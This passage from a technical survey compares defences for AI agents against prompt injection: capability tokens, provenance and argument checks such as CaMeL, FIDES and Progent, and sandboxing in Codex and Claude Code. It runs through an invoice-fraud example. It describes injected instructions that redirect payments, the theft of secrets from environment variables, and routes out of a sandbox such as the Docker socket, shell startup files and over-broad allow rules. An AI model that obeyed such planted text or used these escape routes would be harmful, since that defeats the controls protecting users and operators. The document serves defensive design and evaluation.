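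For example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and file one report in a code repository called `org/proj`. One PDF contains hidden instructions to use `attacker/repo`. If the model drafts a lease for that repository, the checker rejects the lease because it finds no matching words in the user's request. Text from the PDF can still appear in the body of the report. A valid lease covers one report and ends when the agent files it.

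Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-related events from four existing benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe actions and passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks on legitimate ones. When they treated all four sources as equally trustworthy, the checker wrongly accepted 94% of the events it should have rejected, so keeping the sources apart is essential. Replaying recorded events doesn't show how many tasks a working agent would complete. They have not yet measured delay or tested attackers who adapt to the drafting model.

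| Design | Who writes the grant | When it ends | Cost in completed tasks | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | A person writes the policy, and software issues tokens from it | After a set time or number of calls | 3.1 to 11.7 points | Under 0.2 milliseconds for each check |
| PORTICO | A person writes the contract, and the agent can request what it lists | When a trusted event ends the step | 161 of 185 runs completed, against 180 with a fixed list | One extra turn for each grant |
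| IntentCap | A model drafts it within limits the user sets | When the agent uses it | Not measured on a working agent | Not measured |

The measurements come from different tasks and models, so they don't show which design is best. They suggest that the checks themselves take almost no time, and that the main drawback is that the rules fail to anticipate some legitimate work.

### A token for the invoice agent

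The invoice company can borrow from all three designs. When the clerk starts the agent at 9:00 on Monday, she selects the three invoices it should process. Ordinary software combines her selection with the company's standing limits and signs this token:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Holder | Invoice agent, Monday's run |
| Action | Draft a payment |
| Invoices | 2107, 2108 and 2109, once each |
| Amount limit | $5,000 per payment |
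| Expiry | 9:30, or when the agent sends the summary, if earlier |
| Delegation | None |

At 9:10, the agent asks to draft a payment of $1,840 for invoice 2108. The gateway verifies the signature and confirms that the request comes from Monday's run and that the token hasn't expired or been revoked. The action matches, the invoice is on the list and the amount is below the limit. The gateway marks invoice 2108 as used and passes the call to the accounting system.

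An attacker has written in the small print of invoice 2109 that another invoice, number 2051, is overdue and needs payment today. At 9:12, the agent tries to draft a payment of $3,900 for it. The action, amount and time are acceptable, but invoice 2051 isn't on the token's list, so the gateway rejects the request. The agent can't add the invoice, because any change to the token would invalidate its signature.

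The gateway would also refuse if the agent had merely misread a number. Whatever goes wrong, the agent can use this token to draft at most three payments, totaling at most $15,000.

### Objections

Capabilities enforce access decisions, but someone still has to make them. If the clerk selects a fake invoice, the token lets the agent draft a payment for it. AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy for faults before anyone uses it. In one policy, it found that no agent could delete a customer's record because two rules conflicted. Such a program can find contradictions and dangerous combinations, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao accept that it can't make up for a policy that trusts the wrong source.

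PORTICO has the same weakness. When Santos-Grueiro wrongly added the forbidden notes to a contract, the system let the agent read them. Eight templates covered all 70 tasks in one collection, which suggests that people needn't write each contract from scratch, but Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write. IntentCap needs less preparation because it takes its limits from the user's request, but this works only if the user has made the choices explicit. None of the three fully answers the objection. The objection matters least for jobs like invoice processing, where the company can write the rules once and use them every morning.

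A model that drafts grants can also be misled. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues that letting a model set its own limits is circular, because an injection that corrupts the call could corrupt the limits too. (A "capability gate" in that paper is just a filter on which tools an agent sees.) Mellafe Zuvic would therefore keep model output out of the policy entirely, even when people prepare the policy in advance. AgentCap and PORTICO avoid the problem at run time, because the model can request access but can't write the rules.

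IntentCap breaks Mellafe Zuvic's rule but addresses the main concern well, because the checker stops a misled model from exceeding what the user authorised. The model could still choose the wrong item from the user's selection. The protection also depends on labelling each piece of text correctly, which is difficult when a user pastes someone else's document into a request. The prototype sensibly prevents such text from setting destinations or approvals, but it is unclear how well this precaution works until researchers test it against attackers who adapt.

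Rules that a model drafts can also be too strict. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, an earlier system in which the model generates the policy as it works. With GPT-4o and no attack, Progent completed 68% of AgentDojo tasks and AgentCap completed 78%. Progent often blocked legitimate calls because they contained values that its policy didn't cover.

Finally, an agent can do harm with a valid token. The invoice agent's token has no field for the account number, so the agent could draft a payment for invoice 2108 with the correct amount but the thief's account number. AgentCap can block this by checking where the account number came from, but only if the policy marks account numbers as sensitive and invoices as untrusted. IntentCap would require the account number to come from the clerk. PORTICO has no comparable protection, so an agent with permission to edit a file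 can write harmful code in it before the step ends.

Hardy's solution for the compiler suggests a simpler remedy for the payment. The token can point to each supplier's record in the accounting system, which then fills in the account number. The agent never supplies a number, so a false one in an invoice has no effect unless someone has also changed the record. This doesn't work for values the agent has to supply, such as the text of the summary, so the company has to check those separately.

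## Checking the arguments of a call and where its data came from

If the accounting system doesn't fill in account numbers, the invoice agent has to supply them, and a valid token won't stop the agent from copying the thief's number from the small print.

Software can check the account number, for example against a list of suppliers' accounts. It can also track where the number came from and refuse one that came from an invoice.

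### Rules on arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe software that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value on a list or match a pattern in text. In simplified form, the invoice company could write:

```
forbid draft_payment when amount > 5000
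allow  draft_payment when account in supplier_accounts
```

When the agent calls `draft_payment`, Progent finds the rules for that tool and checks the ones that forbid calls first. The payment for invoice 2108 is $1,840, so the limit on amounts doesn't apply. The thief's account isn't on the list, so no rule allows the call, and Progent blocks it by default. It then tells the agent why, so the agent can continue with the other invoices. A rule can also make Progent stop the agent or ask the user what to do.

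These two rules would still let the agent pay invoice 2108 into another supplier's account, so a dishonest supplier who had planted the text could receive the money. To prevent this, the company has to require that each invoice be paid only into the account of the supplier that issued it.

Rules for individual tools are hard to maintain when a company has hundreds of tools. Attribute-based access control instead uses rules about properties, such as whether a tool contacts outsiders. In *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a central server applies such rules to agents on many machines. A rule can refer to the agent's role, the tool's properties and arguments, the address it contacts, and what the agent did earlier in the session. For example, the company could forbid web browsing once the agent has opened the ledger. The server can allow a call, refuse it or send it for review, and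 can consult a model or a person. Luo and colleagues give no figures for how many attacks this stops or how much legitimate work it blocks.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, apply mandatory access control, in which a central policy binds every program and no program can loosen it. Their system, SEAgent, records how information passes between tools, agents and databases during a task, and looks for forbidden paths. One of its policies reads roughly as follows:

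```
Goal:  deny
Path:  tool A -> anything -> tool B
Rule:  A returns unfiltered text from outside, and
       B writes or executes, with moderate or high sensitivity
```

This policy would block the bank-details fraud, because the mailbox contains outside text and drafting a payment is a sensitive action. But it would also block every legitimate payment, since the agent has to read an invoice before paying it. The policy depends on the order of the calls, not on whether the account number came from the mail. The company could add a narrow exception, because SEAgent applies the most specific policy first. SEAgent allows any call that no policy covers, so if the company forgets a case, the agent has too much access, rather than too little as in Progent.

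None of the prompt injections in AgentDojo or InjecAgent succeeded against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues measured false alarms on a different benchmark, where SEAgent wrongly flagged 5.1% of tasks that used three or more tools and none that used fewer. In both false alarms, an agent consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent these alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia.

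### When a model writes the rules

For SEAgent, a model proposed the labels for each tool and people corrected them. In Progent, a model writes a new policy for each task from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. The model then proposes changes to the policy as the agent gathers more information.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the agent is allowed only to search for that email. In it, Alice asks the agent to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on the chat service Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting on Slack to those the agent may use. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rule so that the agent can post only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction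 to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model follows this instruction, it will propose adding the tool that sends mail.

Progent checks each proposal with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that it allows nothing new. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Expansions made up 6% of the updates on AgentDojo.

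*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's output could lead Progent to relax its own limits. The solver prevents this only if somebody reviews the expansions. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in their main tests, to imitate a careless user. Even so, only 1.0% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 39.9% without Progent. On ASB, another collection of attacks, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The solver's verdict made no difference in those tests, so the results show that the model usually wrote good rules. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

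Most of the remaining attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues think even a person would struggle to tell the two kinds of tool apart without knowing in advance which to trust. Rules they wrote by hand using that knowledge stopped all of the attacks.

### Labels that follow the data

A company can list its suppliers' accounts in advance, but not an address that the agent has to look up during the task. Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, attaches labels to data instead of relying on a list. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses an integrity label, which records whether data came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it.

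Data that combines several sources takes the strictest label of any of them. If one source is untrusted, so is the result, and only people who may read every source may read the result. Suppose that the clerk and the manager may read the ledger, and that they and the supplier may read the invoice. The permitted readers of a summary based on both are

{clerk, manager} ∩ {clerk, manager, supplier} = {clerk, manager}.

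The harness checks the labels before any call that has a side effect. It allows a call that changes something only if the decision to make the call and the arguments that matter came from trusted sources. It allows a call that sends data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The rules can also differ between arguments. Costa and colleagues would require a trusted recipient for a message but allow untrusted text in its body, which suits the invoice agent's summary.

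Costa and colleagues give a model's answer the strictest label of anything in its prompt, because it is hard to determine which parts of the prompt influenced the answer. As a result, once an ordinary agent has read one invoice, everything it writes is untrusted and it can't draft any payments.

### CaMeL: one model plans, another reads

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that gets around this problem. It builds on a 2023 design by Willison, who explains CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). CaMeL uses two models. A planning model receives the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A reading model extracts facts from untrusted text and has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls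 and records which earlier values each new value came from.

For invoice 2108, the program might be:

```
invoice = read_invoice(2108)
details = ask_reading_model("Find the amount and account", invoice)
draft_payment(2108, details.amount, details.account)
```

The planted sentence can't add a step to this program, because the planning model never sees it. But it can change the account number that the reading model returns, and Willison acknowledges that the 2023 design had no defense against this. In CaMeL, the number keeps a label showing that it came from the invoice, and a policy on `draft_payment` can block any account number with that label. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an email address that the reading model extracts stays untrusted.

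The policy would also refuse the supplier's real number if it came from the invoice. The program therefore has to get the number from the supplier's record, using the invoice number that the clerk selected. The amount needs a different rule. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a sample policy that forbids a money transfer if either the recipient or the amount is untrusted. The invoice agent couldn't work under that policy, since the amount owed is one of the things it has to read from the invoice. The company could use these rules instead:

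| Argument | Permitted source | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | The clerk's selection | The agent hasn't already used it |
| Account number | The supplier's record | It belongs to the supplier on that invoice |
| Amount | The invoice | It matches the ledger and is no more than $5,000 |
| Text of the summary | Any source | It goes only to the finance manager |

Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL on a case with no such alternative source. A homeowner asked an agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message. CaMeL carried out the correct plan but gave the attacker access. A policy that required a trusted ID would have prevented this, but it would also have refused the daughter's real ID, which was in the same message. If a user asks an agent to take a sensitive value from untrusted text, the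 software has to refuse or ask someone to check the value.

CaMeL's planning model also has to know the format of each tool's output, because it writes the program before any tool has run. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), developers can solve this by adding the format to each tool's description once. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves, for a simple model of CaMeL, that refused requests can also leak private data to an attacker who sees their arguments, while seeing only the name of the refused tool reveals nothing.

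CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they don't naturally express a requirement such as "after drafting a payment, the agent must send the summary". Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program for such requirements before it runs. This also catches a program that would otherwise fail at its last step, for instance because it never requests a required approval. Their method accounts for every way a loop might run, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

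### FIDES: letting the plan change

A CaMeL program can contain conditions, but the planning model has to write them before the program runs. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each step as results arrive. FIDES replaces untrusted results with variable names, which the model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. The model may read a variable's contents, but FIDES then treats the model's later decisions as untrusted.

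FIDES can also restrict the reading model's answer to a question, for example by accepting only yes or no on whether an email requests a meeting. The answer comes from untrusted text but is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy can allow the planning model to act on it. The invoice agent could check this way whether an invoice mentions new bank details and, if it does, leave the invoice for the clerk. An attacker might cause a wrong answer but couldn't use it to supply an account number. Costa and colleagues didn't test restricted answers.

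With GPT-4o, 152 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. But when there was no attack, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the benchmark's four areas, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent. Most of the failures were on tasks that the policy was designed to block. In 43.8% of the banking tasks, the agent couldn't know its next step until it had read some data, often because the user had told it to follow the instructions in a file. This was true of only 5% of office tasks, such as email and calendars. Other failures happened because GPT-4o confused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

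Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to comparing protected agents with unprotected ones, because many real products ask a person to approve each consequential action. They instead measured how many tasks agents could finish without approval. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks this way, FIDES finished 50.1%, and Prudentia, their improved version of FIDES, finished 59.1%. This comparison is fair for a company that would otherwise approve every action, but not for one that would let the agent run unattended.

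Prudentia does better partly because it gives the planning model the labels and policies, so the model can avoid plans that would violate the policies. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data as trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. However, this also endorses everything else in the email, including anything the user overlooked.

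### PACE, and which results are comparable

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two remedies. Before each call, the system traces where the arguments came from and looks for a path by which untrusted or secret data could cause an unsafe effect. Separately, it checks that the user's request authorises the effect, including its target, arguments and budget. If the invoice agent tried to pay the thief, the system would trace the account number to the mailbox and would also find that the clerk had never approved that account.

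Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. They report 79 comparisons of attack success rates, each for one group of attacks against one model. PACE had the lowest rate in 62 and tied for the lowest in 14. Scores for ordinary tasks on the full benchmarks fell by at most three points. The table shows their AgentDojo results, with the success rate of the most effective group of attacks followed by the share of tasks completed.

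| Defence | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0%, 62.6% | 99.8%, 75.7% | 100%, 73.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.3%, 35.1% | 28.1%, 60.0% | 36.1%, 57.0% |
| PACE | 0%, 59.7% | 5.1%, 75.3% | 8.1%, 72.1% |

These rows are comparable because one team ran all three on the same tasks and models. But the same team built PACE and set up its competitors, which can greatly affect the results. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, Li and colleagues found that between 24% and 40% of attacks succeeded against FIDES, more than against an unprotected agent. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, report that no attack on WASP succeeded against Prudentia and that FIDES performed similarly. The teams used different models and may also have labelled the websites differently.

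The developers' own results on AgentDojo are even harder to compare:

| System | Successful attacks, before and after | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 39.9%, 1.0% | Little change |
| SEAgent | 39.1%, 0% | Not measured on AgentDojo |
| FIDES | 152 attacks, none | 84% before, 50% after |

Shi and colleagues accepted every request for wider access when they tested Progent, while Costa and colleagues let FIDES refuse any call that broke a policy. This difference may partly explain why Progent appears to hinder agents much less than FIDES. Costa and colleagues also marked as untrusted exactly those fields that at least one attack in the benchmark used, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing which fields attacks will use.

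Li and colleagues prove guarantees for a stricter version of PACE than the one they tested. In the tested version, the authorisation check can overrule the tracing check and let a blocked call through. They also ran each check separately on 1,167 cases. On the AgentDojo cases, each check stopped every attack, but tracing cut completed tasks from 76.8% to 13.6%, while authorisation cut them to 64.6%. This suggests that most of the practical benefit came from comparing calls with the user's request, and that tracing blocks too much when nothing can overrule it. On the cases from another benchmark, AgentDyn, the complete system cut completed tasks from 66.7% to 33.3%, far more than the three points lost on the full benchmarks.

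### What the checks miss

Someone has to label every source of data and write a rule for every tool that can do harm. Debenedetti and colleagues accept that this is a burden on CaMeL's users, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, finds such policies hard to think through. As with narrow tools, the effort is easier to justify for the invoice agent than for a general assistant. A general assistant also gets more of the tasks that FIDES had to refuse.

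A label records where data came from, not whether it is true. If a forged letter led the clerk to copy a thief's account number into the supplier's record last month, the software will treat it as trusted today. Benchmarks give little evidence on how often labels fail. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that tests the complete record of how an agent arrived at its actions.

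An attacker can also do harm without breaking a rule. Costa and colleagues note that an email could trick the reading model into returning an empty summary. Similarly, a planted sentence could make the invoice summary say that every total matched, which might lead the finance manager to release the payments. Progent doesn't protect against text that steers an agent towards one permitted choice over another, such as a particular seller's product. None of these systems reliably catches mistakes a model makes without an attacker's influence, unless they break a rule.

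Finally, the checks apply only to calls that pass through them. Shi and colleagues warn that Progent's proxy, which sits between an agent and its outside tools, doesn't cover tools built into the agent. Likewise, until the company confines the invoice agent's Python tool, a script it runs could submit the thief's account number to the accounting system without calling `draft_payment`.

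## Confining code execution

Checks on tool calls can't limit what a script does once it is running, so the company needs to run the invoice agent's Python tool in a sandbox.

### Why a list of approved commands isn't enough

Coding agents usually let users write allow rules, which let a class of tool calls run without approval. In Claude Code, for example, the rule `Bash(python:*)` covers every command that starts with `python`. An interpreter such as Python runs whatever code it receives, so allowing it lets the agent do anything the account it runs under can do. The agent can delete files with one line of Python, even if the user would never approve `rm`, the command that deletes files.

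Such rules are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It adds that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, which it calls "essentially equivalent in practice". The wording leaves unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote a rule, so the share of rule-writers who had in effect allowed everything could be almost all or nearly half. Claude Code's auto mode now ignores rules this broad.

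*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports a similar habit inside OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of users let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside its sandbox. One user's settings always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another copy of the agent with no sandbox and no approvals.

Narrow rules work better for commands that do only one thing. OpenAI (2026) lets its engineers' agents run `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change, without asking for approval. But many everyday commands run other code. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, by an NVIDIA team that attacks AI agents to find their weaknesses, cites `pytest`, which runs a project's tests, and `npm install`, which installs packages. A coding agent needs both throughout its work, and an attacker who controls the tests or the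 package can make the command run any code.

Forbidding dangerous commands by name doesn't work either. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Sandlock* that hostile code can rename a forbidden program or write its own version.

### Four layers of a sandbox

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most sandboxes make the kernel block some of these calls, so the limits also apply to every program that a script starts.

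File limits control which folders a program can read and change. Linux has a kernel feature called Landlock for this, and macOS has one called Seatbelt. Bubblewrap, a Linux tool, instead starts the program with a restricted view of the file system. None of the three protects what is inside the permitted folders. A script allowed to write to a project folder can delete the project, or alter a file there that someone later runs outside the sandbox.

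Process limits restrict what other requests a program can make to the kernel. On Linux, a filter called seccomp blocks chosen system calls, and recent versions of Landlock can stop a program from sending signals to programs outside the sandbox. Decisions that depend on the details of a call are harder to enforce. If a supervisor checks the address a program is trying to connect to and then lets the call continue, another part of the program can change the address after the check. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock avoids this by copying the address, checking the copy and making the connection itself. Sandlock can also limit memory and the number of processes, though Wang and Zheng accept that Linux's own resource controls are stronger against a determined attacker.

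Landlock can restrict network connections by port, but not by website, and it doesn't cover every type of traffic. Sandboxes therefore often cut off the network except for one route through a proxy on the user's machine, which checks each destination. Claude Code's sandbox uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS to cut off the network. Anthropic warns that allowing a site as broad as github.com still gives an agent a way to send data out. By default, Claude Code's proxy relies on the site name that the program supplies and doesn't look inside encrypted traffic, so a program can sometimes name a permitted site and reach a different one.

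All three kinds of limit depend on the kernel that the rest of the computer uses, so a flaw in that kernel could let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the code would also have to break out of the software that runs the virtual machine. Micro virtual machines, such as Amazon's Firecracker, are stripped-down versions that start quickly. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) considers them stronger than containers, which package a program with its own files but share the computer's kernel. He does not say whether micro virtual machines are stronger than Seatbelt, because that depends on the attack.

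A separate kernel doesn't make up for overly permissive settings. Help Net Security's *Nono* notes that an agent with too much access still has every key it was given, even inside a virtual machine.

The stronger boundary takes longer to start. Wang and Zheng give start-up times of about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 30 for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker and 300 for Docker. These delays can be noticeable when an agent runs dozens of short commands a minute, but NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* argues that they are often modest compared with the wait for the model.

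### Codex and Claude Code

Codex separates what the agent can do from when it must ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes for the first:

- `read-only`: the agent can inspect files, but needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- `workspace-write`: the agent can also edit files in the project's folder, called the workspace, and run routine commands there.
- `danger-full-access`: there are no limits on files or the network.

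Three approval policies determine when the agent asks for permission. Under `untrusted`, it asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under `on-request`, it works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going outside it. Under `never`, it doesn't ask at all. Using `never` is dangerous with full access, but combining it with `read-only` is the strictest setting, because the agent can't request more access.

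Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` for a project under version control, which keeps earlier copies of every file, and `read-only` for other folders. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that commands have no network access in `workspace-write` unless the user turns it on. They can then reach the whole internet unless the user also enables a proxy with a list of permitted sites. The agent can still search the web, but by default its results come from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages, which reduces its exposure to prompt injection.

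Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but users have to turn it on. Sandboxed commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. By default, they can still read almost the entire computer, including files that contain passwords. They cannot connect to any sites at first, and in the ordinary mode Claude Code asks the user about each new one.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
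|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | Yes | No |
| Network at the start | Off | No permitted sites |
| If the sandbox can't work | Refuses commands whose limits it can't enforce | Runs commands without it, unless the settings forbid this |
| On Windows itself | Has its own sandbox | No sandbox |

Claude Code can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. The user normally has to approve this, but an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. Someone who turned on the sandbox but kept an old allow rule for Python could therefore have scripts running outside it without a prompt. A company that relies on the sandbox needs both strict sandbox mode, which turns off these retries, and the setting that makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start.

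Codex's defaults are safer because they protect people who never open the settings. Claude Code can be nearly as safe with the right settings, and administrators of either product can prevent users from removing the limits. OpenAI, for example, prevents its own staff from choosing `danger-full-access`.

### Three controls that NVIDIA requires

NVIDIA's team considers three controls mandatory for any agent that runs code, because together they block the most serious attacks the team has carried out through prompt injection.

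The first is to block outgoing connections except to known destinations. Otherwise an attacker can make the agent send out passwords and source code, or open a connection that lets the attacker type commands directly. When the team tested agents with strict network limits, the testers had to work through the agent's conversation, which was slower and less reliable. NVIDIA also recommends limiting which servers can look up site names, since a program can hide stolen data in the names it asks about.

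The second is to block writes outside the workspace. Some files in a user's home folder run automatically. On many Macs, for example, `~/.zshrc` runs whenever the user opens a terminal. If a script inside the sandbox can add a line to that file, the line will later run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. An attacker could also put a fake `python` program in a folder where the system looks for commands.

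The third is to block writes to the agent's own configuration files, even inside the workspace. These files can define hooks, which are commands the harness runs at set moments, and list MCP servers to start. Hooks and MCP servers often run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA would require the user to edit these files by hand rather than approve a change through the agent.

Codex, and Claude Code with its sandbox turned on, largely follow the third control. Codex keeps its settings folder read-only inside the workspace. Claude Code protects a longer list of files, and a user can exempt one only by turning off all file limits. Both tools are less strict about another NVIDIA recommendation, that a person approve every exception afresh, because they let a user approve something for the rest of a session. NVIDIA warns that one legitimate approval can then let a later attack through.

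NVIDIA doesn't publish success rates, so the evidence for its list is the experience of one team of attackers. The reasoning behind each control is easy to check, though, and doesn't depend on how well any model behaves.

### Keeping secrets with a proxy

NVIDIA's team got passwords out of agents even with strict network limits. Programs commonly receive passwords and access tokens in environment variables, which any command in the same session can print. The team got agents to print these variables and then read the secrets in the agents' replies.

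A proxy can prevent this by using the secret on the agent's behalf. Nono, an open-source sandbox built on Landlock and Seatbelt, works as follows:

1. The tool receives a phantom credential, a stand-in for the real password or token.
2. It sends a request to an outside service using the stand-in.
3. A proxy outside the sandbox fetches the real credential from secure storage, such as the operating system's password store.
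4. The proxy puts the real credential into the request, but only if the request is going to an approved service.

The tool's access expires when the call ends. A prompt injection can still make the agent print its credentials, but the attacker gets only the stand-in. Claude Code's sandbox has a similar option, and Docker's *Manage credentials* describes one for Docker's sandboxes.

The proxy must see the contents of a request to replace the stand-in, so Claude Code's version decrypts the traffic first. Some requests to Amazon's cloud services fail because they carry a signature that the proxy can't recalculate. Docker also has a setting that passes the real token into the sandbox, which removes much of the protection.

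The method stops an agent from leaking a secret, but not from misusing it. The proxy adds the credential to any request for an approved service, even one caused by an attacker's text, so the proxy itself can become a confused deputy. If the invoice agent reached the accounting system through the proxy with the clerk's credential, it could still change a supplier's bank details. To prevent this, the company would need to give the proxy a credential that can only read the ledger and draft payments.

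### What a sandbox costs

Turning off the network blocks attacks, but it also stops coding agents from installing software, which they need to do constantly. The cloud version of Codex installs software first and then, by default, disconnects from the network before the agent starts work. It also removes any secrets it needed for the installation. This works if the developer knows in advance what the agent will need. Sandlock can instead withdraw network access while the agent is working, for example when it moves from installing packages to running tests.

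Installation remains risky even then, because a package can run code while it installs. NVIDIA's team has exploited this by asking agents to install a malicious library, which looks like a normal request. The team recommends installing packages only from vetted sources.

Upkeep is a larger burden, because some commands fail in the sandbox. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code has a long section on them. Docker doesn't work there at all, most database programs can't connect because they ignore the proxy, and Git on a Mac fails if it connects by SSH. The usual remedy is to list such commands as exceptions, but they then run outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

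Exempting a command from the sandbox can allow more than it appears to. For example, `docker compose` follows instructions in a file that is usually in the working folder. If a user exempts the command, the agent can edit that file and then run the command to carry out the new instructions outside the sandbox. Whoever maintains the exemptions has to notice such cases.

People who find a sandbox tiresome can stop using it. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone if people had to approve them. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustration with such interruptions leads users to choose full access, which protects them less than a looser sandbox would.

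Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents. Twenty-six were using a sandbox, seven had stopped, and 35 had never used one. Of the 33 who had used one, eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked having to set everything up again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Most of those who had never used one hadn't considered it.

Prasakis calls the survey anecdotal, since he recruited people through his own contacts, a start-up community and a university course. A third of them worked in security, so sandbox use among ordinary developers may well be lower. But some may have had a sandbox without knowing it, because 26 of the 68 used Codex, whose sandbox is on by default. Either way, many people won't use a sandbox they have to discover and switch on, which is a good reason to build it in.

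### What stays outside the boundary

A sandbox limits what a program can do directly, but not what it can get other programs to do. The weak points are therefore the programs outside the sandbox that accept the sandboxed program's requests or use its files.

Some sandboxes are built into the agent and cover only some of its tools. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but not its built-in file tools, hooks or MCP servers. Codex's sandbox also leaves out MCP servers and, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*, browsers. When Claude Code runs unattended, Anthropic recommends putting all of it inside a container, a virtual machine or a broader version of its sandbox.

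Others are ordinary services on the same computer. Programs often communicate through a Unix socket, a channel that looks like a file. Docker's socket accepts instructions to start containers, and a container can have access to any file on the machine. A sandboxed script that can reach that socket can in effect leave the sandbox without breaking any limit on files.

A service that several sandboxes share can also connect them to one another and to the internet, as the package cache did at OpenAI. Giving each sandbox its own copy of the service, or read-only access to a shared one, is safer. When sharing is unavoidable, the service should accept only the requests the job needs, and the company should assume that those requests will come from hostile code.

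### Settings for the invoice agent's Python tool

The company first has to decide whether the agent needs Python. If every invoice has one total to compare with one ledger entry, a small tool that subtracts one number from another would be enough, and nobody would have to confine it. But suppose some suppliers give discounts or charge in other currencies, so the calculations vary too much for a fixed tool.

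The agent can write the figures into the script and read the answer from the script's output. Python then needs no files except its own, no network and no passwords. If the agent ran on Codex, the company could start it in an empty folder with settings like these:

```
approval_policy = "never"
default_permissions = "invoice-sums"

[permissions.invoice-sums.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"

[permissions.invoice-sums.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
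"." = "read"

[permissions.invoice-sums.network]
enabled = false
```

The first line prevents the agent from asking to leave the sandbox. The entry `:minimal` lets commands read the system files that common programs need to run, and the next entry lets them read the empty folder. No setting lets them write files. The company also has to remove passwords from the environment variables, because limits on file access don't hide them.

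The agent runs a script that subtracts a discount from invoice 2108, compares the result with the ledger's $1,840, and prints that the two match. If a planted sentence leads the agent to write a script that tries to open the payroll folder, the kernel blocks the attempt. A script that tries to submit the thief's account number to the accounting system can't connect.

The tool's row in the inventory changes as follows:

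| Effect | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reads private data | Everything in the clerk's account | Only figures the agent supplies |
| Takes in outside text | Yes | Only what the agent copies into a script |
| Sends data out | Yes | No |
| Changes state | Yes | No |
| Runs code | Yes | Yes |
| Alters permissions | Yes | No |

The mail and accounting tools are MCP servers in this example, so they run outside the sandbox and keep working under their own limits. The company must make sure that Python can't use either one to run commands or read files.

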